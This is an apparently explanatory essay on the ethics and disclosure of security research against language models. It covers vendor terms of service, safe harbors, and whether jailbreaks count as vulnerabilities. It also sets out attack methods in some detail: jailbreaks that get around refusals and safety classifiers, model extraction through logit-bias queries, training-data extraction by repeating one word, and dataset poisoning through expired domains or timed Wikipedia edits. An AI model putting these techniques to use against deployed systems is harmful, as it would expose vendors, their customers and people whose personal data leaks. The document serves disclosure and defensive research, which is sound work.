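Researchers usually work on private copies of data and models. They replace a small share of the documents in a public dataset with poisoned ones, train an open-weight model on the result, and compare it with a model trained on the clean version. By varying the share, they can estimate how much of the data an attacker would have to control. For a chatbot that looks things up, they can build a private search index containing a few false pages. Some vendors also let customers train a private version of a commercial model. If the vendor's terms permit it, researchers can test poisoned data on that version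 without affecting anyone else's.

A harmless marker can help researchers test whether an attacker could get text into the real data, which a simulation does not show. The researchers publish an invented word and its meaning on a website they own, and later ask the chatbot what the word means. The page does not harm strangers who come across it. Planting a working attack on the open web would require consent from everyone whose system might read it, which researchers can hardly ever get.

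### Terms of service

Even a careful experiment may break the contract researchers accepted when they opened their account. Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching the model's safeguards. Davidson's group concluded that the terms rule out independent research on breaching safeguards, however valuable it is. Extraction can also breach a clause, common in developers' terms, that prohibits using a model's answers to build a competing model.

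It can be hard to find out which terms apply. Google had one set for the Gemini API, another for its APIs in general, and a separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. OpenAI required its own review before anyone used its services for national security or intelligence purposes, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting one. The review requirement could affect a team with a defense grant. Companies also change their terms irregularly, so it helps researchers to save a dated copy when they start.

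Violating a provider's terms of service does not automatically make a paper unacceptable to a conference. In its 2025 guidelines, USENIX said that authors who had done so should discuss their justification in the paper. For 2026, it said instead that authors should at least have evaluated their own risks and concluded that the violation was appropriate in their circumstances. The organizers said a justification would help reviewers, but accepted that some authors might want to leave out some or all of the details.

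USENIX did not include this in its list of main changes for 2026. The most likely reason for the change is that the old rule made authors admit publicly, under their own names, to a breach of contract, and a company's lawyers could quote the admission. The new passage also refers readers to the passage on team wellbeing, which suggests that the organizers saw the legal danger as a risk to team members, including students. The drawback is that, without details, reviewers cannot tell a team that took legal advice from one that never read the terms.

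### Legal risk and suspended accounts

A company that objects to a test can close the researcher's account or sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that this prospect discourages good-faith research. In a version published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they added that companies often disclose little about how they enforce their terms and offer no formal appeal against a suspension. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported in February 2025 that none of the seven developers in their study offered comprehensive protection, and that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws.

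Enforcement is opaque, so nobody outside the companies knows how common such suspensions are. A suspension can ruin a half-finished study, so a team should save its results as it goes and avoid using an account that colleagues depend on. Opening a new account to continue would probably make matters worse, since many providers also forbid evading a ban.

In the United States, the main criminal risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people under this law for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability reporting programs for others, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne sells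 services in this market, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap, but her reading is plausible because a test of whether a chatbot will write racist jokes may not count as security research. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so it would not stop a company from suing.

### What vendors promise researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. HackerOne (2026) published a standard version in January for its customers to adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, and support the researcher if a third party sues. The company also grants a limited exemption from its terms of service, which should remove the usual grounds for suspending an account.

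Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, the promise applies to research that the tester reports to the company while the program is active, and only to systems that the company owns or controls. If a shop builds its chatbot on another developer's model, the shop's promise does not bind the developer. HackerOne customers do not have to adopt the framework, so researchers should check for it on the company's HackerOne profile before relying on it.

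According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process and commissions their work, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. This leaves academics little room to pursue their own research questions. Anthropic generally presumes good faith if researchers follow its rules, but it makes the final decision. Its rules require researchers to test solely to find and report vulnerabilities, a condition that someone who also wants to publish a paper may not meet.

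Anthropic's disclosure policy, which CyberScoop quotes, also limits testers to what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists. One successful jailbreak would be enough for that, but a conference paper needs a success rate, and even the reduced budget of 2,000 queries far exceeds one jailbreak. Authors may struggle to satisfy both the policy and their reviewers without asking the company first.

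Protection can also depend on the type of attack, because companies' promises often cover only research within the scope of a reporting program. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Of the policies that addressed AI flaws, 90% included model extraction in their scope and only 27% included jailbreaking. OpenAI's public safety program also excludes jailbreaks, though the company occasionally runs private campaigns for them on subjects such as biological risks.

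Davidson and colleagues want companies to add to their terms a standard "Research Use" clause modeled on academic software licenses. Until such clauses exist, a team without a safe harbor can ask the vendor for written permission. This takes time, and the vendor may refuse or attach conditions. Before signing, the team should check that those conditions do not include a veto over publication.

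## Deciding whether a jailbreak must be reported

The conference rules on vendor notification apply to vulnerabilities, and none of the four calls for papers settles whether a jailbreak is one. Authors who think it isn't may submit without telling anybody, and a reviewer who thinks it is may then recommend rejection. The argument for notifying the vendor has three premises:

1. A jailbreak is a vulnerability in a deployed system.
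2. Telling the vendor protects people.
3. Telling the vendor costs the researchers little.

Researchers should notify the vendor if the jailbreak is a vulnerability, notification can prevent harm, and notifying takes little effort. The first condition brings the paper under the conference rules. The other two are a reason to notify even without a rule, so showing that "vulnerability" is the wrong word doesn't settle the question.

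### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

Security engineers traditionally count a flaw as a vulnerability if it lets an attacker read private data, alter something without permission or stop a service from working. The attacker's method doesn't matter. Piao and colleagues give the example of a command that leaks sensitive data, which is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model.

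Many jailbreaks do none of these things. If someone gets a chatbot to write an insult, no data leaks and the service keeps running. Google has excluded jailbreaks from its rewards partly because, in words that Piao and colleagues quote, a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". They also compare AI to a spell-checker, which nobody expects to refuse to correct an abusive letter. On this view, AI is new mainly in that the public expects its developers to prevent more kinds of harm.

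But AI developers have encouraged that expectation. They train models to refuse certain requests, add filters to catch what the training misses, and present both as safeguards. Because developers install these controls on purpose, a jailbreak that defeats them is an ordinary security failure. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists private reward programs for finding "vulnerabilities in our models" alongside programs for conventional security flaws.

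Google's point about the user's own session also holds only if the harm stays in that session. Most software flaws let an attacker harm people who use the product, but in a jailbreak the attacker is the user, and the victim may be a stranger who receives a fraudulent email the model wrote. *The Menlo Report* told researchers to look for "human-harming potential," which covers this stranger, while the traditional definition may not.

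Even so, people can disagree about whether a particular trick bypasses anything. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to the models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer. Simon Willison, a software developer who collected the statements that followed, reports in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (2026) that Anthropic believed the order was a response to a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" of Fable 5.

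Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the government's report at Anthropic's request and without pay. Testers had asked Fable 5 to review some insecure code for security issues, and it refused. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it complied, and they turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thought the model was working as intended, since people who defend computer systems need this kind of help every day. A conference reviewer could agree or disagree with her in good faith.

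The decision is difficult partly because, as Anthropic observed, there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed its own framework, and Quartz (2026) reported that the company was developing an industry-wide version with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn the jailbreak into a weapon, and how easily others could discover the method.

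Until such a scale exists, authors can use a simpler test. A jailbreak is worth treating as a vulnerability if it defeats a safeguard in a product people can use and its answers help with serious harm more than a search engine would. Two vendors already make a similar distinction. OpenAI lists rude language and easily searchable information as examples of jailbreak results it will not reward, and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a version archived in March 2025, excluded harms that were already possible with other tools. The rewriting program from the earlier example, which gets most forbidden requests answered, would probably pass this test, while a prompt that produces one insulting poem would not.

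### Does telling the vendor protect anyone?

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the vendor can repair the flaw, but vendors doubt they can repair jailbreaks. Google wrote that complete mitigation "may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI wrote that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Piao and colleagues, who quote both companies, suggest that vendors are selling products they admit they can never fix, at least not directly.

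Even without a complete fix, a vendor can train a filter on the new method, search its logs for accounts that are using it, or remove a setting that the attack depends on. For example, the preprint *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) described an attack that disguised requests so that filters did not recognize them. It worked only when the user switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Thomas Rivasseau of McGill University told a researcher at Anthropic that the easiest remedy was to keep reasoning switched on.

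On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, which returns an error if a user tries to disable reasoning. Rivasseau would like to think the report contributed, but acknowledges companies were already moving in this direction. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the report made a difference. The case shows that a jailbreak report can contain a specific and fairly simple remedy, though Rivasseau thinks the disguise may still get past the filters.

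Some repairs only make an attack harder. In the preprint *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, independent researcher Utkarsh Kanwat (2026) studied safety classifiers, which are small models that check text before a larger system acts on it. An attacker could trick them into judging the wrong piece of text. Kanwat reported that extra training cut the attack's success rate on one classifier from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. An attacker who could see the classifier's scores and keep adjusting the text still beat the retrained version on 47 of 50 test items. The training would stop someone who copied the attack from the paper, but not a patient attacker with that access. The partial repair is still worth having because many ordinary attackers copy existing attacks.

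Reporting a jailbreak can be useful even when the vendor already knows the technique exists. Anthropic, for example, pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks, so it may have already seen a widely shared prompt. But it may not know whether the prompt works on a particular model, how often, and for which requests. Researchers usually have those measurements because they need them for the paper.

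The objection does hold against a long disclosure window. If the method is already on public forums, attackers don't need to wait for the paper, so authors have little reason to delay publication, though they still have some reason to notify the vendor.

Notifying the vendor of a jailbreak usually gives some protection, though less than it does for a flaw that one patch can fix. It helps most when the method is new and the report identifies something the vendor can change.

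### What notification costs

A jailbreak paper already contains most of what a vendor needs, so writing the report may take only a day or two, but finding someone to read it can take longer. Rivasseau wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20, received no meaningful feedback, and found no other way to report a jailbreak. Rivasseau then emailed researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers. One replied, took a detailed report, and promised to pass it to the right teams.

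Anthropic's disclosure policy on HackerOne lists a model bug bounty mailbox for jailbreak reports, while its Transparency Hub lists the user-safety address. A researcher who is willing to report can easily miss one of them, so it is safest to write to both.

The other two companies were easier to contact, but only one replied. Rivasseau used OpenAI's content report form on May 20 and received useful replies within days. Two reports sent to Google the same day, through the reporting tool inside Gemini, received no answer. By June 5, Gemini 3 Flash seemed to give shorter and less harmful answers to the attack. That may have been a coincidence, but Google could also have acted without replying, so a lack of reply is poor evidence that a company did nothing.

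A report to the vendor may also reveal a breach of its terms of service. The paper will usually reveal the same breach, so reporting the jailbreak mainly brings the legal risk forward by a few months.

Reporting an attack to many vendors takes less work per vendor than reporting it to one, because the team can send the same description with different measurements. The third premise therefore holds for most teams, provided that they only have to send each vendor a clear report through a reasonable channel. It would fail if they had to get a reply.

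### When the vendor's program excludes jailbreaks

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of flaws, but most bounties that mention jailbreaks exclude them. An author could reasonably ask why anyone should report a jailbreak to a company that has said it doesn't want such reports.

Piao and colleagues provide the best evidence on how common this is. They took their 264 companies from product lists in nine AI categories by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's reporting rules on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found documents from 168 companies, and 48 of these explicitly mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how many companies accepted or excluded some of the main types of flaw.

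| Type of flaw | Companies that accept reports | Companies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks represents three of the 11 companies that mentioned them. Only about 1% of the whole sample had said in writing that they accept jailbreak reports. Model extraction has a much higher acceptance rate, which Piao's team thinks is because it threatens the company's own property, while a jailbreak more often threatens somebody outside the company.

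Eight companies said they excluded various AI flaws because the flaws had no demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the problems could not be reproduced reliably. A good jailbreak paper should answer the first and last objections, since it explains what the model's answers would let someone do and measures how often the attack succeeds.

The largest group in the study, 115 companies, had reporting rules or a hosted program but had not updated them to address AI. These companies may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, did not mention AI flaws in its policy but had fixed one that let attackers run their own code through prompt injection.

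Company policies also lagged behind research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was shorter for attacks on language models. Asana, a project management software company, accepted prompt injection reports in 2020, a year after academics had shown that specially chosen text could manipulate a model's output. Piao and colleagues group jailbreaks with prompt injection in this comparison and give no date for the first company to accept jailbreak reports. They also caution that a company may have fixed AI flaws under its general rules long before it mentioned them, so the actual delay may have been shorter.

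The three largest developers of commercial models in these studies now exclude most jailbreaks from their public reward programs but accept reports of them through other channels.

OpenAI allows exceptions case by case if a flaw offers a direct path to user harm and there are specific steps the company could take to fix it. Its biology bounty also pays for one kind of jailbreak, a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that works on all of the company's biosafety questions. In July 2026 the company made the bounty an ongoing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants must apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement, so a team that wants to publish should find out before joining what the agreement would prohibit.

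Anthropic leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code, but asks researchers to report them by email with enough detail to replicate the problem. It has also paid for some jailbreaks. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to find universal jailbreaks that could get past filters Anthropic had not yet released. After the Fable 5 dispute, the company opened a HackerOne program for jailbreaks of that model that help with cyberattacks.

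Google started a separate reward program for AI flaws in October 2025. The program excluded jailbreaks and prompt injection, although SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that Google encouraged researchers to report them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the company wants these reports sent through the tools inside its products. Rivasseau used that channel and received no reply.

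A researcher who reports a jailbreak that the vendor's bounty excludes will therefore probably not be paid, may have no promise of legal protection and may not get an answer, but the company may still want the report. In a paper, the exclusion is a weak reason for not having notified anyone, because a reviewer can find the alternative channel in a few minutes. The lack of any reporting channel, as at 96 companies in Piao's sample, is a stronger reason, though researchers could still try a general contact address.

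### A known technique on a new model

In the preprint *ADVERSA*, independent researcher Harry Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested three new commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, in 15 automated conversations. The attacks used disguises that other researchers had already described, such as presenting a harmful request as academic work. Four conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them on the first message. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any of the three companies before publishing, on the grounds that the techniques were widely known and the study had found no new technical vulnerability.

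This is a good reason for publishing without a disclosure window, but a weaker one for sending no report. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact prompts from the paper because they might help attackers, but the same prompts could also help the vendor. The companies probably lost little by not getting a report in this instance, because each model was tested only once on each of the five harmful goals, too few attempts to establish how often it fails. A report on a larger study would have been more useful to them.

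The authors could meet most of the duty to report by sending the vendor a short message with the prompts and results when the experiment ends. This would also protect them at IEEE S&P, whose notification rule has no exception for known techniques. They could reasonably skip the message if the vendor had already published the same weakness in the same model or had withdrawn the model.

Conferences publish work on known jailbreaks. *"Do Anything Now"*, a CCS 2024 paper by Xinyue Shen and colleagues that Owiredu-Ashley cites, analyzed jailbreak prompts that people had shared publicly. Vendors could find those prompts themselves, so the useful part of a report to them would be which prompts still worked and on which models.

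In *JailbreakScope*, which USENIX accepted for its 2026 symposium, Zeqing He and colleagues examined what happens inside five language models under seven jailbreak strategies. They found that the attacks strengthen the parts of the models that produce agreement and suppress those that produce refusal. A vendor might use this explanation to design better training, but it is not an urgent warning about a new attack.

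### A new technique that works on several vendors' models

All three premises are strongest when a technique is new and affects several commercial models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined elements of earlier attacks into a single prompt in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, a preprint that refers to the CCS rules. The attack's success rate ranged from 36% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 99% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They sent technical reports to the safety teams of OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on January 21, 2026, and were still in the disclosure process when they submitted the paper.

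The researchers' combined attack succeeded 60% of the time on a test model they had protected with several layers of safeguards, while four earlier methods succeeded 1% to 42% of the time. A company that had defended against each earlier method could still have been surprised by the combination. These results count against the argument that the attack didn't need to be reported because vendors already knew the techniques it combined.

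Wang's team also tested an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 3. They did not list Meta among the companies they notified, and they had no clear reason to notify it. Other developers had deliberately retrained that version not to refuse requests, so an attack on it revealed no failure of Meta's safeguards.

When an attack affects several vendors, notifying them all on the same day is fairest. Otherwise one company gets a head start, and a visible change to its model could reveal the attack while the others are still exposed. A lower success rate does not justify leaving out the most resistant vendor, because a method that works a third of the time is still useful to an attacker who can retry.

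The jailbreak probably also works on models that the team did not test. Researchers cannot write to every AI company, but they can ask the vendors they notify to pass the warning on. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that developers should tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Researchers cannot rely on competing vendors to warn each other, which strengthens the case for USENIX's suggestion of going through a coordinating body such as CISA.

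It can also be unclear who the vendor is. A bank's chatbot may run on another company's model, and the bank may not disclose which one. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which developer to contact. If the attack works on the underlying model, researchers should report it to the developer first, because a fix to the model can protect every product built on it. The bank needs its own report if the attack depends on something the bank added, such as a connection to customers' accounts.

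### An open-weight model that cannot be recalled

The developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies already downloaded. It can release a better version and warn its users, but anyone can keep the weaker one. Notifying the developer therefore protects fewer people than notifying the vendor of a hosted model, which can change the model for all its customers at once.

Reporting a jailbreak of an open-weight model to its developer still protects some of the people who run it. Many of them want the safeguards to work, and will install an update or add a filter if someone tells them about the problem. The developer is usually best placed to reach them, and may also offer a hosted version of the model, which it can repair directly.

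Kanwat's preprint concerns this situation, since at least four of the five classifiers were open-weight models. Kanwat reported the attack to all five vendors in October 2026, the same month the paper is dated, so they had at most a few weeks to respond before its release. None had replied by the time of writing. Kanwat published the paper, test data and the partial defense without an embargo because an informal description of the attack was already public.

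That description was Kanwat's own blog post from September. It appeared before the vendors received their reports, which removed most of the benefit of telling them privately. A researcher who intends to notify a vendor should do so before posting about the attack anywhere, including on a personal website.

Publishing the defense was the more helpful decision because it lets people who run downloaded models apply it without waiting for the developer. For an open-weight model, a long disclosure window makes sense mainly when the developer is preparing a new version or has a hosted one to fix. Otherwise, a short notice period gives the developer time to prepare a warning, and a longer one mostly leaves operators unaware of the problem.

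Authors have a reason to be careful about what they publish, because working prompts will succeed on old downloaded copies of a model for as long as anyone keeps them.

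## Finding who can fix an extraction or poisoning flaw

A jailbreak report usually goes to the company whose safeguard failed. The right recipient for an extraction or poisoning flaw is harder to find, because the people who can fix it are often not the people it harms, and they may not work for the company that trained the model. Authors therefore need to work out who controls the part that has to change. This is normally the company that runs the API in the case of model extraction, but for poisoning it may be a volunteer who maintains a list of web addresses, the programmer of a download tool, or an encyclopedia's technical staff.

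### Model extraction and the company that runs the API

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues attacked services that train models on data their customers upload and answer queries to those models. One of the services, BigML, let customers charge other people for each query. If someone copied a customer's model, the customer would lose income, but only BigML could change what its API returned.

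Copying the simplest models takes only algebra. A logistic regression model that sorts inputs into two classes multiplies each of an input's d features by a weight, adds a constant β, and converts the total into a confidence p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

An attacker who receives p can reverse the conversion, because ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each answer gives a linear equation whose only unknowns are the d weights and the constant β, so d + 1 random queries are almost always enough to find them. A model with more than two classes has more weights and takes more queries, but the researchers copied a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service with 650 queries, which cost seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

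For the online attacks in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), the researchers trained the target models in their own accounts, so they exposed no other customer's model. On BigML, they set up a model from one account and copied it from another. They told the affected services in February 2016, about six months before presenting the paper at USENIX Security, and reported no changes by any of them. BigML responded publicly that September with Atakan Cetinsoy's *Hype or Reality?* (2016), a blog post prompted by a *Wired* article that had wrongly said the company did not answer its questions.

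Tramèr and colleagues found that attackers could still copy many models after the obvious repair, which was to return only the predicted class without the confidence, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Rounding the confidences to four or five decimal places did not help, and BigML already rounded to five. The vendors could therefore make copying harder, but only by withholding useful information from honest customers.

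### A language model's last layer

Vendors changed their APIs after Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered a small part of several OpenAI models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The attack targets the model's last step, which multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix W to score every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but h, called the hidden dimension, is usually only a few thousand.

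Each list of scores is computed from only h numbers, so at most h of the lists can be linearly independent. An attacker can find h by collecting the scores for many random prompts and counting the independent lists. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the model's true hidden dimension. A standard matrix decomposition of the same scores then gives W, apart from an unknown h × h transformation.

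Commercial APIs didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities, a form of the scores, for only the top five tokens. But it also let customers add a bias to any token's score, a feature meant to steer the model toward or away from certain words. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five. They compared each token's score with that of the token that would normally have come first, subtracted the bias, and repeated this for the rest of the vocabulary.

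Recovering the full matrix cost $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. For a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding just the hidden dimension cost $800. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, and the method does not extend to earlier layers. The result still mattered because nobody had extracted exact parameters from a commercial language model before.

According to the timeline on the paper's website, the researchers had known the method since 2020 but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working attack in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several popular ones that were not, because variants of the attack might work there. After a 90-day disclosure window, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both restricted queries that combined the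 bias setting with log-probabilities. Anthropic did not need to change its API, which had never offered the bias setting.

The attack is still possible under the restriction, but Carlini and colleagues estimated that it is about ten times more expensive than when an attacker can use both features in the same query. Removing the bias setting would have reduced the risk more, but developers have legitimate uses for it, such as forcing a model to answer in a fixed format. The two companies chose a fix that disrupted legitimate customers less but left some of the risk.

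The researchers also got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything from its models. They tested only OpenAI's models because no other company had given them advance permission. OpenAI confirmed their measurements and asked them not to publish the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They agreed, did not extract that model's matrix, and deleted the data they had collected. They published the dimensions of three older models that OpenAI had retired.

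Few teams could expect such an easy exchange. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so they had colleagues at the two companies that had to make the fixes. Rivasseau had to email strangers at Anthropic to report a jailbreak, which is probably more typical.

Carlini and colleagues presented the paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, so the rules of the four security conferences did not apply to it. The researchers followed those conferences' customs anyway. Security researchers may bring the same habits to any conference, so this case is weak evidence that the rules themselves make researchers careful.

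ICLR, another machine learning conference, accepted a smaller extraction attack on the same kind of output. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed that 20 log-probabilities from a single query reveal the number format a model uses to compute its scores. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one. This might mildly interest a competitor, but it doesn't expose any customers. A short message to the vendor would be proportionate, because the vendor can decide whether to return less exact numbers.

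### When the stolen item belongs to a customer

Someone other than the vendor may own what the attacker recovers. Some people sell prompts that make an image generator produce a particular style. In a prompt-stealing attack, the attacker reconstructs the prompt from a finished image.

USENIX accepted *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy*, by Zehang Deng and colleagues, for its 2026 symposium. They found that existing attacks recovered less of a prompt's valuable content than earlier papers had reported, because those papers measured only whether the meaning was similar. They then built a stronger attack and tested two defenses. One altered images to confuse the attacker, but offered only limited protection against attackers who adapted to it. The other, a watermark in the prompt that let the owner recognize a stolen copy, worked consistently.

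The watermark helps the owner prove theft but does not prevent it. It also needs cooperation from whoever sells or stores the prompts, which may be a marketplace with no connection to the company that trained the model. A team that reports such an attack only to the model's developer may fail to reach the business that can best protect the sellers. The BigML case was similar, except that the company that could fix the flaw also had the contract with the people at risk.

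### Training data in GPT-2 and ChatGPT

The search for who can fix a training-data extraction flaw also starts with the model's developer, but the flaw is harder to repair. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) chose GPT-2 to limit harm, because OpenAI had released the model publicly and trained it on public web pages. They generated large amounts of text and picked out passages to which GPT-2 assigned unusually high probability compared with a second measure, such as another model's estimate. With help from GPT-2's creators, they confirmed that more than 600 of 1,800 candidates were word-for-word copies of training text.

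One copied passage contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. The researchers masked such details in their paper, which appeared at USENIX Security in 2021. They got permission from the person in their main example to include it. They also told OpenAI about their findings, but because people had already downloaded GPT-2, the warning was mainly useful for OpenAI's later models.

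ChatGPT was a different target, because OpenAI ran it and could change it. OpenAI had also trained it to behave as a helpful assistant, which seemed to hide its training data. Under ordinary prompting, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to long copied passages. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes how to get around this training by asking the model to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a few hundred repetitions, the model often began producing unrelated text, some of it copied from the training data.

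To identify text the model had copied from its training data, the researchers searched nine terabytes of public web text for matching passages of at least 50 tokens. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. They also checked 15,000 of the model's answers for personal information and found that 16.9% contained real details it had memorized about dozens of people.

The researchers found the flaw on July 11, 2023, and told OpenAI on August 30. They allowed 90 days before publishing. They later thanked OpenAI for working with them to mitigate the flaw, but did not describe what the company changed. They also informed the developers of the open-weight models in the study.

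Fifty days passed between discovery and notification. In early August, several other people independently found the same behavior and posted about it, without realizing that the text was training data. USENIX gives the risk of such independent discovery as its reason for immediate notification. The paper was a preprint at the time and later went to ICLR, so no security conference's committee had to judge the delay.

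OpenAI could block the request to repeat a word, but that would not remove what the model had memorized. Nasr and colleagues showed this by prompting two models with the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted. ChatGPT completed the last 50 tokens correctly only 3.5% of the time, while a related OpenAI model with less training as a chat assistant did so 75% of the time. A different prompt might therefore still extract the same passages from ChatGPT.

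Developers have to make a lasting repair during training, and even then it may not work. They can remove duplicate documents, since models memorize repeated text more readily, but Nasr's team found that this reduced memorization only slightly in one family of models. Differentially private training mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any single document can influence the model, but it slows training and usually makes the model less accurate. Researchers reporting training-data extraction can ask the vendor to block the prompt now and to change how it prepares data for the next model.

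### The people whose details come out

Besides the researcher and the vendor, an extraction flaw can affect the person whose address appears in a model's output. This person has usually never agreed to anything, may not use the product, and probably doesn't know that the model contains their details. Both *The Menlo Report* and the ethics analysis that USENIX required in 2026 cover such people.

Carlini and colleagues used the idea of contextual integrity to answer the possible objection that the details were already public. Under this idea, information can be shared properly in one setting and improperly in another. The person in their main example had posted contact details for a software project. If a chatbot gives the same phone number to a stranger who asked about something else, it uses the number in a way the person did not intend. This argument is persuasive for a home address, but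 less so for a company's published switchboard number.

Researchers still have to decide whether to contact the people whose data they extracted. If they want to use one person's details as an example, asking that person's permission is plainly right. To reach dozens of people, they would have to use the extracted contact details, and they would alarm strangers about a problem those strangers can do little to fix. Some addresses would also be out of date, so a letter about one person's data could reach someone else.

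It is usually better for researchers to tell the vendor, over a secure channel, which passages they extracted so that it can filter them. They can then mask the details in the paper and delete their copies once the results have been checked. If the original web page is still online and clearly exposes something by mistake, such as a list of patients, the researchers should also tell the page's owner. Contacting a person whose data was extracted makes sense when that person faces serious danger and can act on the warning, for instance by changing a leaked password.

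The vendor's interests may also conflict with those of the people whose data it used. A company may prefer that nobody learn what it trained on, while a writer may want proof that it used her work. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, by Meng Tong and colleagues, forthcoming in the USENIX 2026 proceedings, shows how someone could look for such proof. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and developers build it from text similar to the model's training data. Tong's team inferred from the tokenizer alone whether that text had included a given dataset.

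This is a privacy leak for the developer, and the researchers proposed a defense against it, but the leak may be the only evidence available to the owner of a dataset. Researchers who write such a paper should still notify the developer, but an ethics analysis that lists only the developer's losses would be incomplete.

### Two ways to poison a public dataset

When training data is poisoned, there may be no single company to notify. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), published at IEEE S&P in 2024, studies how an attacker could get harmful data into collections that many developers use. It examines whether an outsider could really alter the data, which earlier researchers had mostly assumed in order to study the effects.

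The split-view attack exploits the way developers share large image collections. Storing and distributing hundreds of millions of images is expensive and legally risky, so the maintainer publishes only a list of web addresses with a caption for each image. Each user then downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. By then, some of the websites have closed and their domain names have expired. Anyone can buy an expired name and use the old address to serve a different image from the one the maintainer saw.

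The researchers examined ten such datasets and calculated how much of each an attacker could control by buying expired domains. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of 400 million. With $1,000, the share ranged from 0.02% to 0.79%, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired, but even the new COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release.

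They then tested how much damage this could do by training an image-recognition model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The attacker cannot edit the captions, so the researchers chose images that already had useful ones and whose domains would have cost no more than $1,000 altogether. The poisoned model mislabeled a chosen picture in 60% of trials. In a similar test, they made a safety filter treat a harmless picture as sexual content more than 90% of the time.

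Their other attack, called frontrunning, applies to datasets built from regular snapshots of a website that anyone can edit. English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out when an article would be copied and change it just beforehand. Wikipedia's volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but the false version would stay in the snapshot even after they restored the page.

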